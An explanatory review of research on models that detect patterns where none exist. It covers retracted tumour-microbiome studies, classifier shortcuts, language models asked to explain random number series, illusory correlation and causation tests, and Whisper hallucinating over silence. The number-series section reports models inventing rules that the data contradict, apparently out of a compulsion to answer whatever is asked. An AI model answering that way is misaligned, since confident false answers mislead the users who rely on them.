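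*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, after other publications had cited it 610 times. The editors wrote in the notice, which Retraction Watch reprinted, that expert review had determined that some of the findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the study, nevertheless maintained that its major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

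More than a dozen other studies had built on the same data. One had used the data to predict how long patients would survive and how they would respond to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025, *Retraction Note*) withdrew their study after they reanalysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce the results.

The 2025 study by Gihawi and colleagues also repeated the search in a British dataset of 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer, where differences between laboratories were small. The models' median AUC was 0.85, but when a model identified a tumour as the type it was meant to detect, it was typically right only 18% of the time. This can happen despite a high AUC because each type is rare compared with all the others combined, so even a modest false positive rate produces more false positives than true ones. Colorectal cancer was the exception, at 95%, and the only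 type for which the model did significantly better than one that always answered no. Two other collections of samples confirmed that colorectal tumours have distinctive microbes, which is unsurprising given how many bacteria live in the bowel.

Some links between microbes and cancer are real, but the claim that nearly every cancer has its own microbial signature has not held up. In the recount by Ge and colleagues, 50 of 64 cervical tumours had more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, a known cause of that cancer. *The new microbiome on the block*, a 2025 review, argues that decades of experiments support the presence of microbes in at least a few types of tumour.

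### Confident labels from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues found that image classifiers also rely on features that mean nothing to people, unlike an X-ray marker or a laboratory's correction, which a person can understand once someone points it out. They named the problem overinterpretation. Using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they blanked out each picture pixel by pixel, always choosing the pixel whose loss least reduced the classifier's confidence in its answer. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 of 1,024.

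One network scored 92.5% on both the full pictures and the leftover pixels, with slightly higher confidence on the leftover pixels. Four people who tried to name the objects from the same kind of leftover pixels scored 19.2%. These pixels came unaltered from real photographs, unlike the static and patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved to fool classifiers. The same method applied to ImageNet showed that one network recognised a pizza mainly from the plate and the table, and a traffic light from the sky.

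To test whether the leftover pixels carry information or the network is just overconfident, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the leftover pixels of the training pictures. These networks scored 92.5% on the leftover pixels of the test pictures. However, the first network's answer determined which pixels survived, so their arrangement may give away the label, which would be another form of leakage through preprocessing. Randomly chosen pixels don't have this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of each picture still scored about 50%, where guessing would give 10%. Scattered pixels in this dataset therefore do predict the label, though perhaps not as well as the 92.5% score suggests.

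### Whether the data or the network is at fault

Arguably, nothing is wrong with the network in any of these cases. Its developers trained it to predict labels, the hospital does predict them, and nothing in the data marks the hospital as the wrong clue. The X-ray experiment supports this view, since equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were enough to close the gap between the test score and the Indiana score. The cancer case also supports it, since decision trees had the same problem. Carter and colleagues lean toward this view too, and doubt that better training methods alone can make up for datasets full of such cues.

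A dataset usually contains many features that predict the label, and the data alone do not determine which of them a network will use. Carter and colleagues took the pixels that were enough for one network to score 94.8% and showed them to a second network of the same design, trained on the same pictures from a different random start. The second network scored 25.8%. The training method also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. When Carter and colleagues blanked out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.5% to 91.0%, but accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. The photographs and labels were the same, so the difference came from how the network learned.

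Newer networks are better at recognising objects and disease than those in the X-ray and pixel experiments, but they will not necessarily avoid the problem. A network that can detect finer detail in a lung can also detect finer traces of the scanner, and training rewards it for using both. In the cancer case, Zhu and colleagues put much of the blame on researchers, who had applied a normalisation method designed for human gene activity to microbial counts that are mostly zero.

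An easy safeguard is to check how well the records alone predict the label, as with the ranking by hospital that reached 0.861 and the prediction from tissue source that reached 0.92. If a model does little better than this, its performance is not evidence that it detects anything else. The check only works for differences that were recorded. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues found out how the network did this only when they looked through the images by hand. The emergency department used another manufacturer's scanners, and the hospital's archive stored those images with black and white reversed.

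## Language models asked for the rule behind random numbers

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can answer that there is no pattern. Ishikawa and colleagues tested how often models do so by asking five of them to explain each of 724 series of integers, some with a simple rule and some from a random number generator.

### The series and the request

Arithmetic series add the same number each time (8, 9, 10, 11, 12), and geometric series multiply by the same number (3, −6, 12, −24, 48). In difference series, the gaps grow by a constant amount, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22. Three "quasi" categories follow the same rules but have one term that is off by one, as in 8, 10, 10, 11, 12. The last two categories contain 100 random series each. One uses integers from 1 to 99, and in the other, each number exceeds the last by 1 to 10.

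The request began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence" and ended with the first five terms and three dots. It also told the model not to include all the numbers together in its answer, which ruled out repeating the list. Ishikawa and colleagues chose five terms because a simple curve fits four too easily, while six or more make it clearer that a series is random.

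The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. Of these, o3, o4-mini and Gemini are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers used o3 to mark all 3,620 answers because marking them consistently by hand would have been difficult. They gave o3 a description of how they had generated each series, and it classified each answer as the intended rule, a different but correct rule, an incorrect rule, or a statement that the series is random. A statement of randomness counted as a success except on pure arithmetic, geometric and difference series.

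| Success rate | Arithmetic | Geometric | Difference | Quasi-arithmetic | Quasi-geometric | Quasi-difference | Random, increasing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 100% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 51.9% | 55.6% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 56.8% | 25.9% | 64.0% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 70.0% | 44.0% | 31.0% |
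| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 21.0% | 12.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 100% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 41.7% | 34.1% | 41.8% | 35.4% | 26.8% |

On average, the models labeled only 12.8% of the random series as random. Llama scored 0%, giving a wrong rule for all 100 series. o3 and o4-mini gave some far-fetched rules based on atomic numbers, tarot cards, football players and telephone country codes, none of which matched the numbers.

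The reasoning models did better on random series than the other two, but reasoning may not help models find rules in general. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight models on tasks with hidden rules and found that the reasoning models did consistently worse.

### False rules and empty rules

A model can succeed on a random series without finding a real pattern. In a trial before the main experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues gave the models the random series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. GPT-4.1 answered that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. That rule gives 33 and then 9, but the next number would be 40 instead of 25, so the rule is false.

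Gemini's rule was more elaborate. The series starts with 2 and 33, and from then on the term in position n is the square of 2n − 3, plus two if n is odd and at least five. This gives 9, 25 and 51, so the rule fits all five numbers. A quartic, a polynomial of degree four, also fits them. Taking the gaps between the terms, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on, leaves a single −125 in the fourth row. A quartic has constant fourth gaps, so repeating the −125 and working back up gives its next term.

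| | | | | | | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 2 | 33 | 9 | 25 | 51 | −68 |
| Gaps | | 31 | −24 | 16 | 26 | −119 |
| Second gaps | | | −55 | 40 | 10 | −145 |
| Third gaps | | | | 95 | −30 | −155 |
| Fourth gaps | | | | | −125 | −125 |

The quartic gives −68 as the sixth term, while Gemini's rule gives 81. The five numbers give no reason to prefer either, and a polynomial of degree five could fit them and produce any sixth term.

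These rules fit the numbers but don't explain them, because stating each rule takes at least as much information as listing the numbers. Specifying one integer from 1 to 99 takes log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits, so listing five takes about 33 bits. The quartic also needs five numbers, the first entry in each row of the table (2, 31, −55, 95 and −125), and most of them are larger than the originals. Gemini's rule states two of the five terms outright and adds a special case for the last one.

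An arithmetic series passes this test easily. In this experiment, the first term and the step are each between 1 and 9, so specifying both takes 6.3 bits, plus a few more to say that the series is arithmetic. Five terms are therefore enough to reveal a simple rule when there is one.

Counting the bits in an English sentence is harder. In ordinary computer text, 33 bits is about four characters, so any sentence would be too long. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a more generous measure, based on the probability a language model gives each piece of the sentence, given the pieces before it. A piece with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so common phrases take few bits. But a rule can take many bits even when its name is short. Hernández-Orallo notes that just picking out one entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences takes almost 20 bits.

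Hernández-Orallo also requires that no rival rule of similar complexity predict a different next term. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this requirement. Writing the nth letter n times makes the next letter c, but writing one a and then every other letter twice makes it d. Showing more terms usually resolves the ambiguity, because a list becomes more complex with every term while a real rule stays the same.

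Few of the random series can have had a rule worth stating because, as with long binary strings, there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. In any given description language, fewer than one in a thousand series of five integers from 1 to 99 can have a rule that saves 11 bits or more. By this standard, "no rule" was the right answer for nearly all 100 random series, and most of the rules that o3 accepted as judge must have been empty or nearly so.

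### Permission to answer "random"

The request presupposes that a pattern exists, much like a mathematics problem with a false premise. A model might reasonably conclude that the user knows of a rule and wants a best guess. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an extra sentence saying that the model "may respond that it is a random series" if it found no significant regularity.

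On random series, the average share of "random" answers rose from 12.8% to 75.8%. The table divides each model's 100 answers into "random" answers, rules that o3 accepted as correct, and false rules.

| Model | "Random": before | After | Accepted rule: before | After | False rule: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 83 | 3 | 0 | 92 | 17 |
| o3 | 28 | 87 | 24 | 7 | 48 | 6 |
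| o4-mini | 14 | 93 | 29 | 4 | 57 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 30 | 14 | 0 | 69 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt eliminated most of the false rules from four of the models. Evidently these models could already give the right answer, but the original wording had discouraged it. Llama went from 100 false rules to 14 with no change to its weights.

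Gemini was the exception, giving as many false rules as before even though it answered "random" in 30 cases instead of 17. The original wording therefore can't fully explain Gemini's errors. Ishikawa and colleagues tried only these two wordings and do not establish why Gemini differed from the other models.

The presupposition also does not fully excuse the false rules under the original prompt. It gave the models good reason to try hard to find a rule, and perhaps to offer an empty one, but little reason to offer a rule that the five numbers in the question contradict, as they did for 73% of the random series. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that the models have something like a compulsion to answer whatever the user asks.

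Permission to say "random" did not make the models give up too soon on the simple series. Average success stayed at 100% on arithmetic series and rose slightly on geometric and difference series. But the models did worse on series with one wrong term.

### One wrong term

o3 described the series 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as an arithmetic progression that adds eight each time, although the last term would then be 33. Gemini correctly described a similar series, 1, −5, 25, −125, 626, as powers of −5 with a fifth term one greater than the rule gives.

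Average success on the three quasi categories was between 34% and 42% with the original request, a little better than on random series. When the models were allowed to answer "random", it rose to between 45% and 54% on the quasi categories and to 78% on random series. Ishikawa and colleagues compare this to Bacon's idols of the tribe, because the models were most likely to give a false rule when the series looked orderly.

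o3's answer to 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 can be read as overstating a real pattern, whereas GPT-4.1 made one up for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. o3 ignored the last term, but a series with one wrong term still has a pattern, and a short description can include the error. Saying which of the five terms is wrong takes 2.3 bits, and saying whether it is too high or too low takes one more. The whole description is still far shorter than 33 bits. A person might also take the 32 for a typing error, though a careful answer would mention it.

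With the extra sentence, o4-mini called 59 of the 100 quasi-difference series random, up from none, and the scoring counted each of these answers as a success. A series such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 is much closer to following a rule than to being random, so these answers look more like missed patterns. Some of the improvement on quasi series is therefore an artefact of the scoring.

### A model as the judge

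o3 also marked its own answers, so Ishikawa and colleagues could check whether it accepted them. It accepted only 52 of the 100 answers it had given for random series under the original request. These were all 28 answers of "random" and 24 of the 72 that proposed a rule.

Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced false patterns even where it recognised them as incorrect, but their evidence shows only that o3 could find the errors when asked to look for them. As judge, o3 worked from a separate prompt that included a description of how the researchers had made the series and a specific rule to check. Its verdicts therefore don't establish that it had noticed the errors when it first answered.

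The judge, o3, also made mistakes. In the trial, the researchers had marked 21 answers by hand, and its verdicts matched theirs on 17. Three of the four disagreements were only about whether a correct rule was the intended one. In the fourth, o3 rejected the true but uninformative rule that, after the opening 85, the series 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 cycles through the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers. The other four candidates for judge matched the hand marking on 14 or 15 answers, and three of them accepted a false rule from o4-mini about primes and squares.

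Twenty-one answers are too few to measure the judge's error rate, and choosing the judge from five candidates on those same answers slightly inflates its score. The success rates could easily be off by several percentage points. The main result is more reliable, because a judge can easily recognise when a model has answered "random", and an error of a few points could not produce a rise from 12.8% to 75.8%.

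A computer could do much of the judging if models had to write their rules as programs. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) asks models for a program that prints a given sequence, then runs it. In some of its examples, Llama 3.1 405B tried to use patterns in the sequence, but its program printed something else. Running the program shows whether the rule is false, and comparing the program's length with the sequence's shows whether the rule merely restates the sequence.

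### Coin flips and the length of a pattern

An earlier experiment used a neutral question from the start. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3.5 lists of heads and tails and asked whether each came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. Each list repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, for a varying number of flips. The researchers were studying in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

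GPT-3.5 was highly confident that the list was random when it was short. As the list grew, the model abruptly became highly confident that the list was not random. This happened with all nine patterns, but at different lengths.

Bigelow and colleagues explain how such a switch can arise. A fair coin produces any particular list of n flips with probability 2^(−n). If the shortest program for the list takes K bits, they give the non-random explanation a probability of 2^(−K). The evidence then favours randomness while n is less than K, and the pattern once n is greater. Suppose a repeating pattern takes 12 bits to describe. After 6 flips, randomness is 2^6 = 64 times as probable as the pattern. After 12 flips the two are equally probable, and after 18 the pattern is 64 times as probable. This is the same comparison as the 33-bit test for five integers, with one bit for each flip.

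GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and OpenAI had withdrawn the main version the study used by January 2024. The result is still of interest because even this weak model readily answered "random" when the question offered that option. It does not give a false positive rate, because these lists had a pattern.

The same models were poor at producing random sequences. When Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for flips of a weighted coin, it produced too few long runs of heads or tails, the same mistake people make when they invent coin tosses. When asked for flips of a fair coin, it mostly produced heads and tails in strict alternation. Later models also have biases. *FLIPS* (2026) cites a study in which each of six models had its own biases in choosing random numbers, and *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) uses such biases to identify which of 51 models wrote a list of 294 integers.

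A poor generator of random numbers may still be good at recognising them, and a network trained to predict sequences doesn't necessarily predict patterns in all of them. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) measured how many bits per digit a network needed to encode the binary digits of π, which follow a rule but look random to anyone who doesn't know it. The network needed one bit per digit throughout, as it should for coin flips, so its predictions reflected no pattern. For the Kolakoski sequence, whose terms give the lengths of its own runs, it needed only 0.11 bits per digit after a hundred thousand digits.

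### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the number-series experiment on models released in 2026. Recent tests of rule-finding mostly use problems that have a rule. Hernández-Orallo's test, whose twelve models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6, excluded random series because each sequence needed a rule that was clearly better than the alternatives. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026) and *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models propose sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule, which always exists. One prompt in *Failing to Falsify* is an instruction to test sets that contradict the model's current idea, which would also be good advice for random series. In HYDRA, a later test by Masato Todo and others, six models formed and checked hypotheses about realistic situations and succeeded 74.3% to 90.3% of the time.

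The closest recent evidence comes from a guessing game in which players see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said in all ten runs that 41 was likely, because all the numbers were odd. Only 18% of the eleven human players agreed. Three random integers are all odd about one time in eight, so three odd numbers are weak evidence for a rule about odd numbers.

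Wu and colleagues picked this example because the models differed sharply from people on it, so it is not typical. The numbers also came from a program and were not null data. The example suggests that these models can still commit to a simple rule on little evidence, but it does not show how often they would offer a rule that contradicts the numbers. Measuring that with 100 random series and both wordings would take only 200 short requests per model.

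## Language models judging correlation and cause where the evidence shows none

Judgements about correlation and cause are harder to mark than rules for number series, because they extend to people or medicines that no one has observed. Two research groups have given language models versions of the tests psychologists use to study how people make such judgements. Both reported that the models infer relationships the evidence doesn't support, but both results depend partly on which answers the researchers counted as correct.

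### Equal shares, unequal numbers

An illusory correlation is a perceived link between two things that are unrelated in the data. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed people 39 statements about members of two groups. Good behaviour featured in 18 of the 26 statements about the larger group and 9 of the 13 about the smaller, and the rest described bad behaviour. The share of good behaviour was 69% for both groups, but participants estimated it at 66% for the larger group and 56% for the smaller. Many psychologists regard illusory correlation as one source of prejudice against minorities.

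Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used the same numbers for two communities of animals. They asked nine models, 100 times each, and about 100 people which community they would take a teammate from. The second task was to choose between buying shares in a company with 16 good and 8 bad reports and buying shares in one with 8 good and 4 bad. The third was to rate how likely pairs of events were to be connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain".

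| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Average rating of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues take 50% as the unbiased result in the first two tasks and 4 in the third. By that standard, the models on average showed a stronger illusion than people in all three. Asking the models to think step by step narrowed the gap. Their average went from 31 to 20 percentage points below the human figure for the smaller community, and from 9 to 6 points below it for the smaller company.

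The models may not have been reporting a correlation. In the animal task, they had to give a preference based on a "general impression" and were told in the prompt that there was no right or wrong answer. Even a model that had not associated either community with better behavior had to name one, and it would not necessarily name each half the time.

### Whether preferring the larger group is a mistake

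Even a reader who cares only about good behaviour has a reason to prefer the larger group. The statements are a sample, and the useful question is how the next animal from each community is likely to behave. Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, applies a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to Hamilton and Gifford's numbers. Suppose that, before reading anything, the reader considers every rate of good behaviour from 0% to 100% equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. After g good and b bad reports, the expected rate is

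(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

The rule gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. Both are below the observed 69% because the rule moves estimates towards 50%, and it moves them further when there are fewer reports.

Costello goes too far in concluding that the supposed illusion is the correct inference. A reader who expects nearly all animals to behave well should adjust the estimates for both groups upwards, the smaller group's by more, and so rate the smaller group higher. A reader who expects both groups to behave alike has no reason to prefer either. The uniform prior makes choosing the larger group defensible, but not compulsory. It also predicts a gap of about one percentage point, whereas Hamilton and Gifford's participants gave a gap of ten.

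As a control, Mai and colleagues removed two good reports from the larger community, leaving 16 good and 8 bad, which gave the smaller community a higher share of good reports. In another version, each community had 13 reports and the same share of good ones. The table shows how often four models chose the smaller community or, in the equal version, the one that had originally been smaller.

| Model | 18:8 against 9:4 | Equal numbers and shares | 16:8 against 9:4 |
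|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 41% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 48% | 35% |

All four still preferred the larger community when its record was worse. With a uniform prior this is a mistake, since the expected rates are 65.4% for the larger and 66.7% for the smaller. But the uniform prior is only one option. A reader might reasonably think before starting that rates near 50% are more likely than extreme ones. A common way to express this is a Beta(5,5) prior, which is equivalent to adding five imaginary good reports and five bad ones to each group's count. (The uniform prior adds one of each.)

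| Good and bad reports, larger against smaller | Observed rates | Expected, uniform prior | Expected, Beta(5,5) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:8 against 9:4 | 69.2%, 69.2% | 67.9%, 66.7% | 63.9%, 60.9% |
| 16:8 against 9:4 | 66.7%, 69.2% | 65.4%, 66.7% | 61.8%, 60.9% |
| 12:6 against 6:0 | 66.7%, 100% | 65.0%, 87.5% | 60.7%, 68.8% |

With the Beta(5,5) prior, the larger community is still the better choice at 16:8 against 9:4. The result changes sides when the number of imaginary reports of each kind, a, passes 8/3, or about 2.7. The reason is easier to see if the expected rate is written as

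1/2 + (g − b) / (2(g + b + 2a)).

When a is large, the ratio of the two groups' denominators is close to 1, so the group with the bigger surplus of good reports over bad ranks higher. That surplus is 8 for the larger community and 5 for the smaller one, so the control doesn't prove that the models made an error.

A better control would give both groups the same surplus, as in the last row of the table. The smaller group then has the higher expected rate for every value of a. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) uses these numbers to show that Laplace's rule can't account for human judgements, because people in comparable experiments still tend to favour the larger group. Bott's explanation is that people rely on the totals and lose track of how many good and bad reports each group had. Here there are 18 reports about one group and 6 about the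 other, and 18 of the 24 are good. Seven different tables have these totals, and the larger group does better in five of them, so someone who remembered only the totals would be right to favour it. A language model has every report in its prompt, so it would have less reason to rely on the totals.

The existing data contain evidence that the models give too much weight to the number of reports, at least if they are meant to be judging behaviour. In another control, each community had 13 reports, of which 7 were good in one community and 9 in the other. With a uniform prior, the better community has an advantage of 13 percentage points, and the four models chose it between 61% and 80% of the time. In the original task, the larger community's advantage was only one point, but each model chose it more often than it had chosen the better community in the control, between 68% and 95% of the time.

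That comparison doesn't show how the models interpreted the extra reports. They might have counted good reports and ignored the bad, or chosen the community with more information available, which is a sensible way to avoid an unpleasant surprise. Part of the effect also wasn't due to the number of reports. When both communities had equal records, GPT-4o chose the originally smaller one only 37% of the time, probably because of the other community's label or the particular statements about it. Mai and colleagues attribute the effect to an overall impression of how frequent good reports are. Their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time and whose results are open to doubt.

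Mai and colleagues told three smaller models to ignore the totals and choose the community with the higher proportion of good reports. The proportions were equal, so the instruction gave no basis for choosing either community. DeepSeek's 8B model then chose the smaller community 50% of the time, up from 28%, but Llama's rate rose only from 17% to 25% and Gemma's from 11% to 24%.

### Ambiguous events

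In one story from the third task, an employee notices a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker, and is refused a promotion the next day. In the other, the families of the owners of three rival construction companies all stay at the same guesthouse, and then all three companies raise their prices sharply. Mai and colleagues treat a rating of 4, or "uncertain", as the answer the evidence supports.

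This baseline is doubtful too. A competition authority would want to investigate a meeting between competitors followed by a joint price rise, so "somewhat likely" is a reasonable answer. The stories also mention few facts besides the suspicious ones. A reader may assume that the writer included the emails because they matter, much as a request to explain the regularity in a series suggests that there is one. People's average rating was also above 4.

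Comparing each model's ratings across different versions of the stories avoids the need for a correct rating. Mai and colleagues wrote one version with evidence against a connection, such as a promotion decision made before the emails, and another with direct proof of one, such as records showing that the coworker had influenced the committee.

| Model | Evidence against | Original story | Direct proof |
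|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models' ratings moved in the right direction when the evidence changed. But GPT-5.2 rated the original stories, which described a suspicious coincidence, only 0.74 points below the versions with a documented connection and 3.69 points above the versions whose timing was evidence against one. The 0.74-point gap is hard to defend whatever the right rating for the original stories, because records of the coworker's influence should raise the rating by much more. Qwen rated the original stories about halfway between the other two versions. GPT-5.2 also gave an average of 6.17 when the researchers added eight more stories, so its high ratings don't depend on the first two. It was the newest of the nine models, from December 2025,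 and only Llama 4 Scout gave a higher average for the original pair.

### A treatment that makes no difference

In the contingency judgment task, psychologists show people a series of cases in which a possible cause is present or absent and an outcome does or doesn't follow. They then ask how strongly the cause produces the outcome. The usual measure of the true relationship is

ΔP = (share with the outcome when the cause is present) − (share with the outcome when it is absent).

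If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and 40 of 100 untreated patients recover, ΔP, the difference between the two recovery rates, is zero. People often judge that a treatment with a ΔP of zero works, particularly when most patients receive it and most recover. In that case, someone who attends mainly to the treated patients who recovered will count many successes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios of this kind, each listing 20 to 100 patients. Some named real treatments such as paracetamol, some alternative ones such as acupuncture, and others used invented names or labels such as "medicine A". They asked models to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving only the number.

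The median score was 75.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models. (An appendix gives 75, 50 and 50 for the same runs.) GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, while Claude did so 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%. The models rated invented and unnamed treatments slightly higher, if anything, than the rest, so familiarity with the treatment doesn't explain the high scores.

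### What a score above zero means

Carro and colleagues count any score above 0 as some degree of illusion. Their statistical test applies this rule very strictly, because it leaves out scores of exactly 0 and checks whether the rest fall above 0 more often than below, although the scale has no scores below 0. If a model answered 0 in 995 scenarios and 1 in the other five, the test would find an illusion at the 5% level, because five positive scores out of five would have a probability of only 1 in 32 if positive and negative scores were equally likely.

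The best answer for a careful reader is also slightly above zero. In one list that Carro and colleagues print, 13 of 26 treated patients and 3 of 6 untreated patients recover. The rates are equal, but six untreated patients are too few to rule out that the treatment helps or harms. With uniform priors for both rates, the expected effect is zero, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If the scale records the effect in percentage points and counts every harmful effect as 0, the average score is about 8. Scores of 5 or 10 are therefore not evidence of an illusion, but a score of 75 is far higher than the data could justify.

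Some of the excess may come from the prompt, which defined 50 as "quite effective" and offered no label for "uncertain" or "slightly effective". A model might also be scoring the share of treated patients who recover, which would be a different mistake from finding a difference between the two groups where none exists. Comparing each score with the recovery rate in its scenario could distinguish these mistakes. Scenarios in which the treatment works could too, but Carro and colleagues leave those to future work. Without them, it is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini would score effective treatments much higher or give about 75 to everything.

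Carro and colleagues had no human participants either. The nearest comparison is an experiment in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (Ng, Lee and Lovibond, 2023), which showed 119 people a light that was on or off, followed by an electric shock or no shock to a fictional man. The shock came 75% of the time whether the light was on or off. People who rated the light's effect from 0 to 100 gave an average of 56.79. Others used a scale from −100 to 100, where negative ratings meant that the light prevented shocks, and gave an average of 39.29. The correct answer, 0, is at one end of the shorter scale, so people who are unsure can err only upwards, and people tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

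People's average on the 0 to 100 scale is below GPT-4o-mini's mean of 75.7 but above Claude's 40.5 and Gemini's 33.1. The tasks differ too much to rank people against the models, because the participants saw one case at a time and had to remember them, while the models received the whole list at once. But the figures do not support the idea that all three models were more prone to the illusion than people.

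The usual test makes further assumptions about people that may not hold for models. Lee, Chow and colleagues point out that it assumes participants have no prior beliefs about the cause and that a single number can capture what they have learned. The prompt in the medical task described a drug in trials that could "potentially" resolve a crisis, and doctors don't usually test a drug without some reason to think it works. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that prior beliefs affect conclusions whenever the sample is finite. A favourable prior could justify a moderate score after 20 patients, but it is a poor justification for a high score after 100 patients who did no better with the drug than without it.

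Models also seem less prone to the error when they answer in words. In an earlier version of the study, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the same three models to write news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between the popularity of a first name and a company's share price. When given the role of a journalist, GPT-4o-mini claimed or suggested a cause in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. A separate study had found the same kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. Headlines are prone to exaggeration, so the experiment does not cleanly test what a model concludes from data, but it shows how much the apparent size of the problem depends on the form of the answer.

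### Newer models

No one appears to have published results from the contingency judgment task on models released in 2026. The closest test is *CausalDS* (2026), which asks models causal questions about datasets. All twelve models it tested, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable, scored 100% on its eleven questions about association, though scores on some other kinds of causal question varied widely. Current models can evidently tell whether two columns of data are related when asked to. In the contingency task, GPT-4o-mini had to give a number immediately, without any working. A model that first calculated the two recovery rates would probably do much better.

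The high ratings for ambiguous stories may be harder to remove, since the stories contain nothing to calculate. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' ratings in that task, but they remained 11% above people's on average.

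## Speech and image models given silence, noise or no input

The correct transcript is empty when nobody speaks in a recording, and if a user asks about a picture but forgets to attach it, the model should reply that the picture is missing. Many models fail in these cases, even though they don't involve the disputes over the right answer that complicate research on correlation and cause.

### How a speech recogniser writes over silence

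Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, remains one of the most widely used speech recognisers. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into lists of numbers that describe the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every token a probability based on the audio and the tokens already written. In the simplest setting, it picks the most probable one. The transcript ends when the decoder picks a special end token.

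The decoder is therefore a language model that also receives audio. Clear speech largely determines the next token, but when the audio is silent, the decoder relies on what transcripts usually contain. Suppose it gives "thank" a probability of 40% at the first step and the end token 30%. It writes "thank", after which "you" might have a probability of 95% whatever the audio contains. The finished transcript doesn't show that the first choice was close. The decoder could have ended the transcript at once, whereas the softmax of an image classifier has no "none of these" option.

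Whisper has a safeguard against this. The decoder also assigns a probability to a "no speech" token, and the standard software can discard the transcript if that probability is above 0.6. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the same decoder produces both the transcript and the evidence for rejecting it.

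### "Thanks for watching"

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech, including animal noises, machinery, artificial noise and silence. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. The ten most common outputs accounted for half. One of the rarer outputs was "subtitles by the amara org community".

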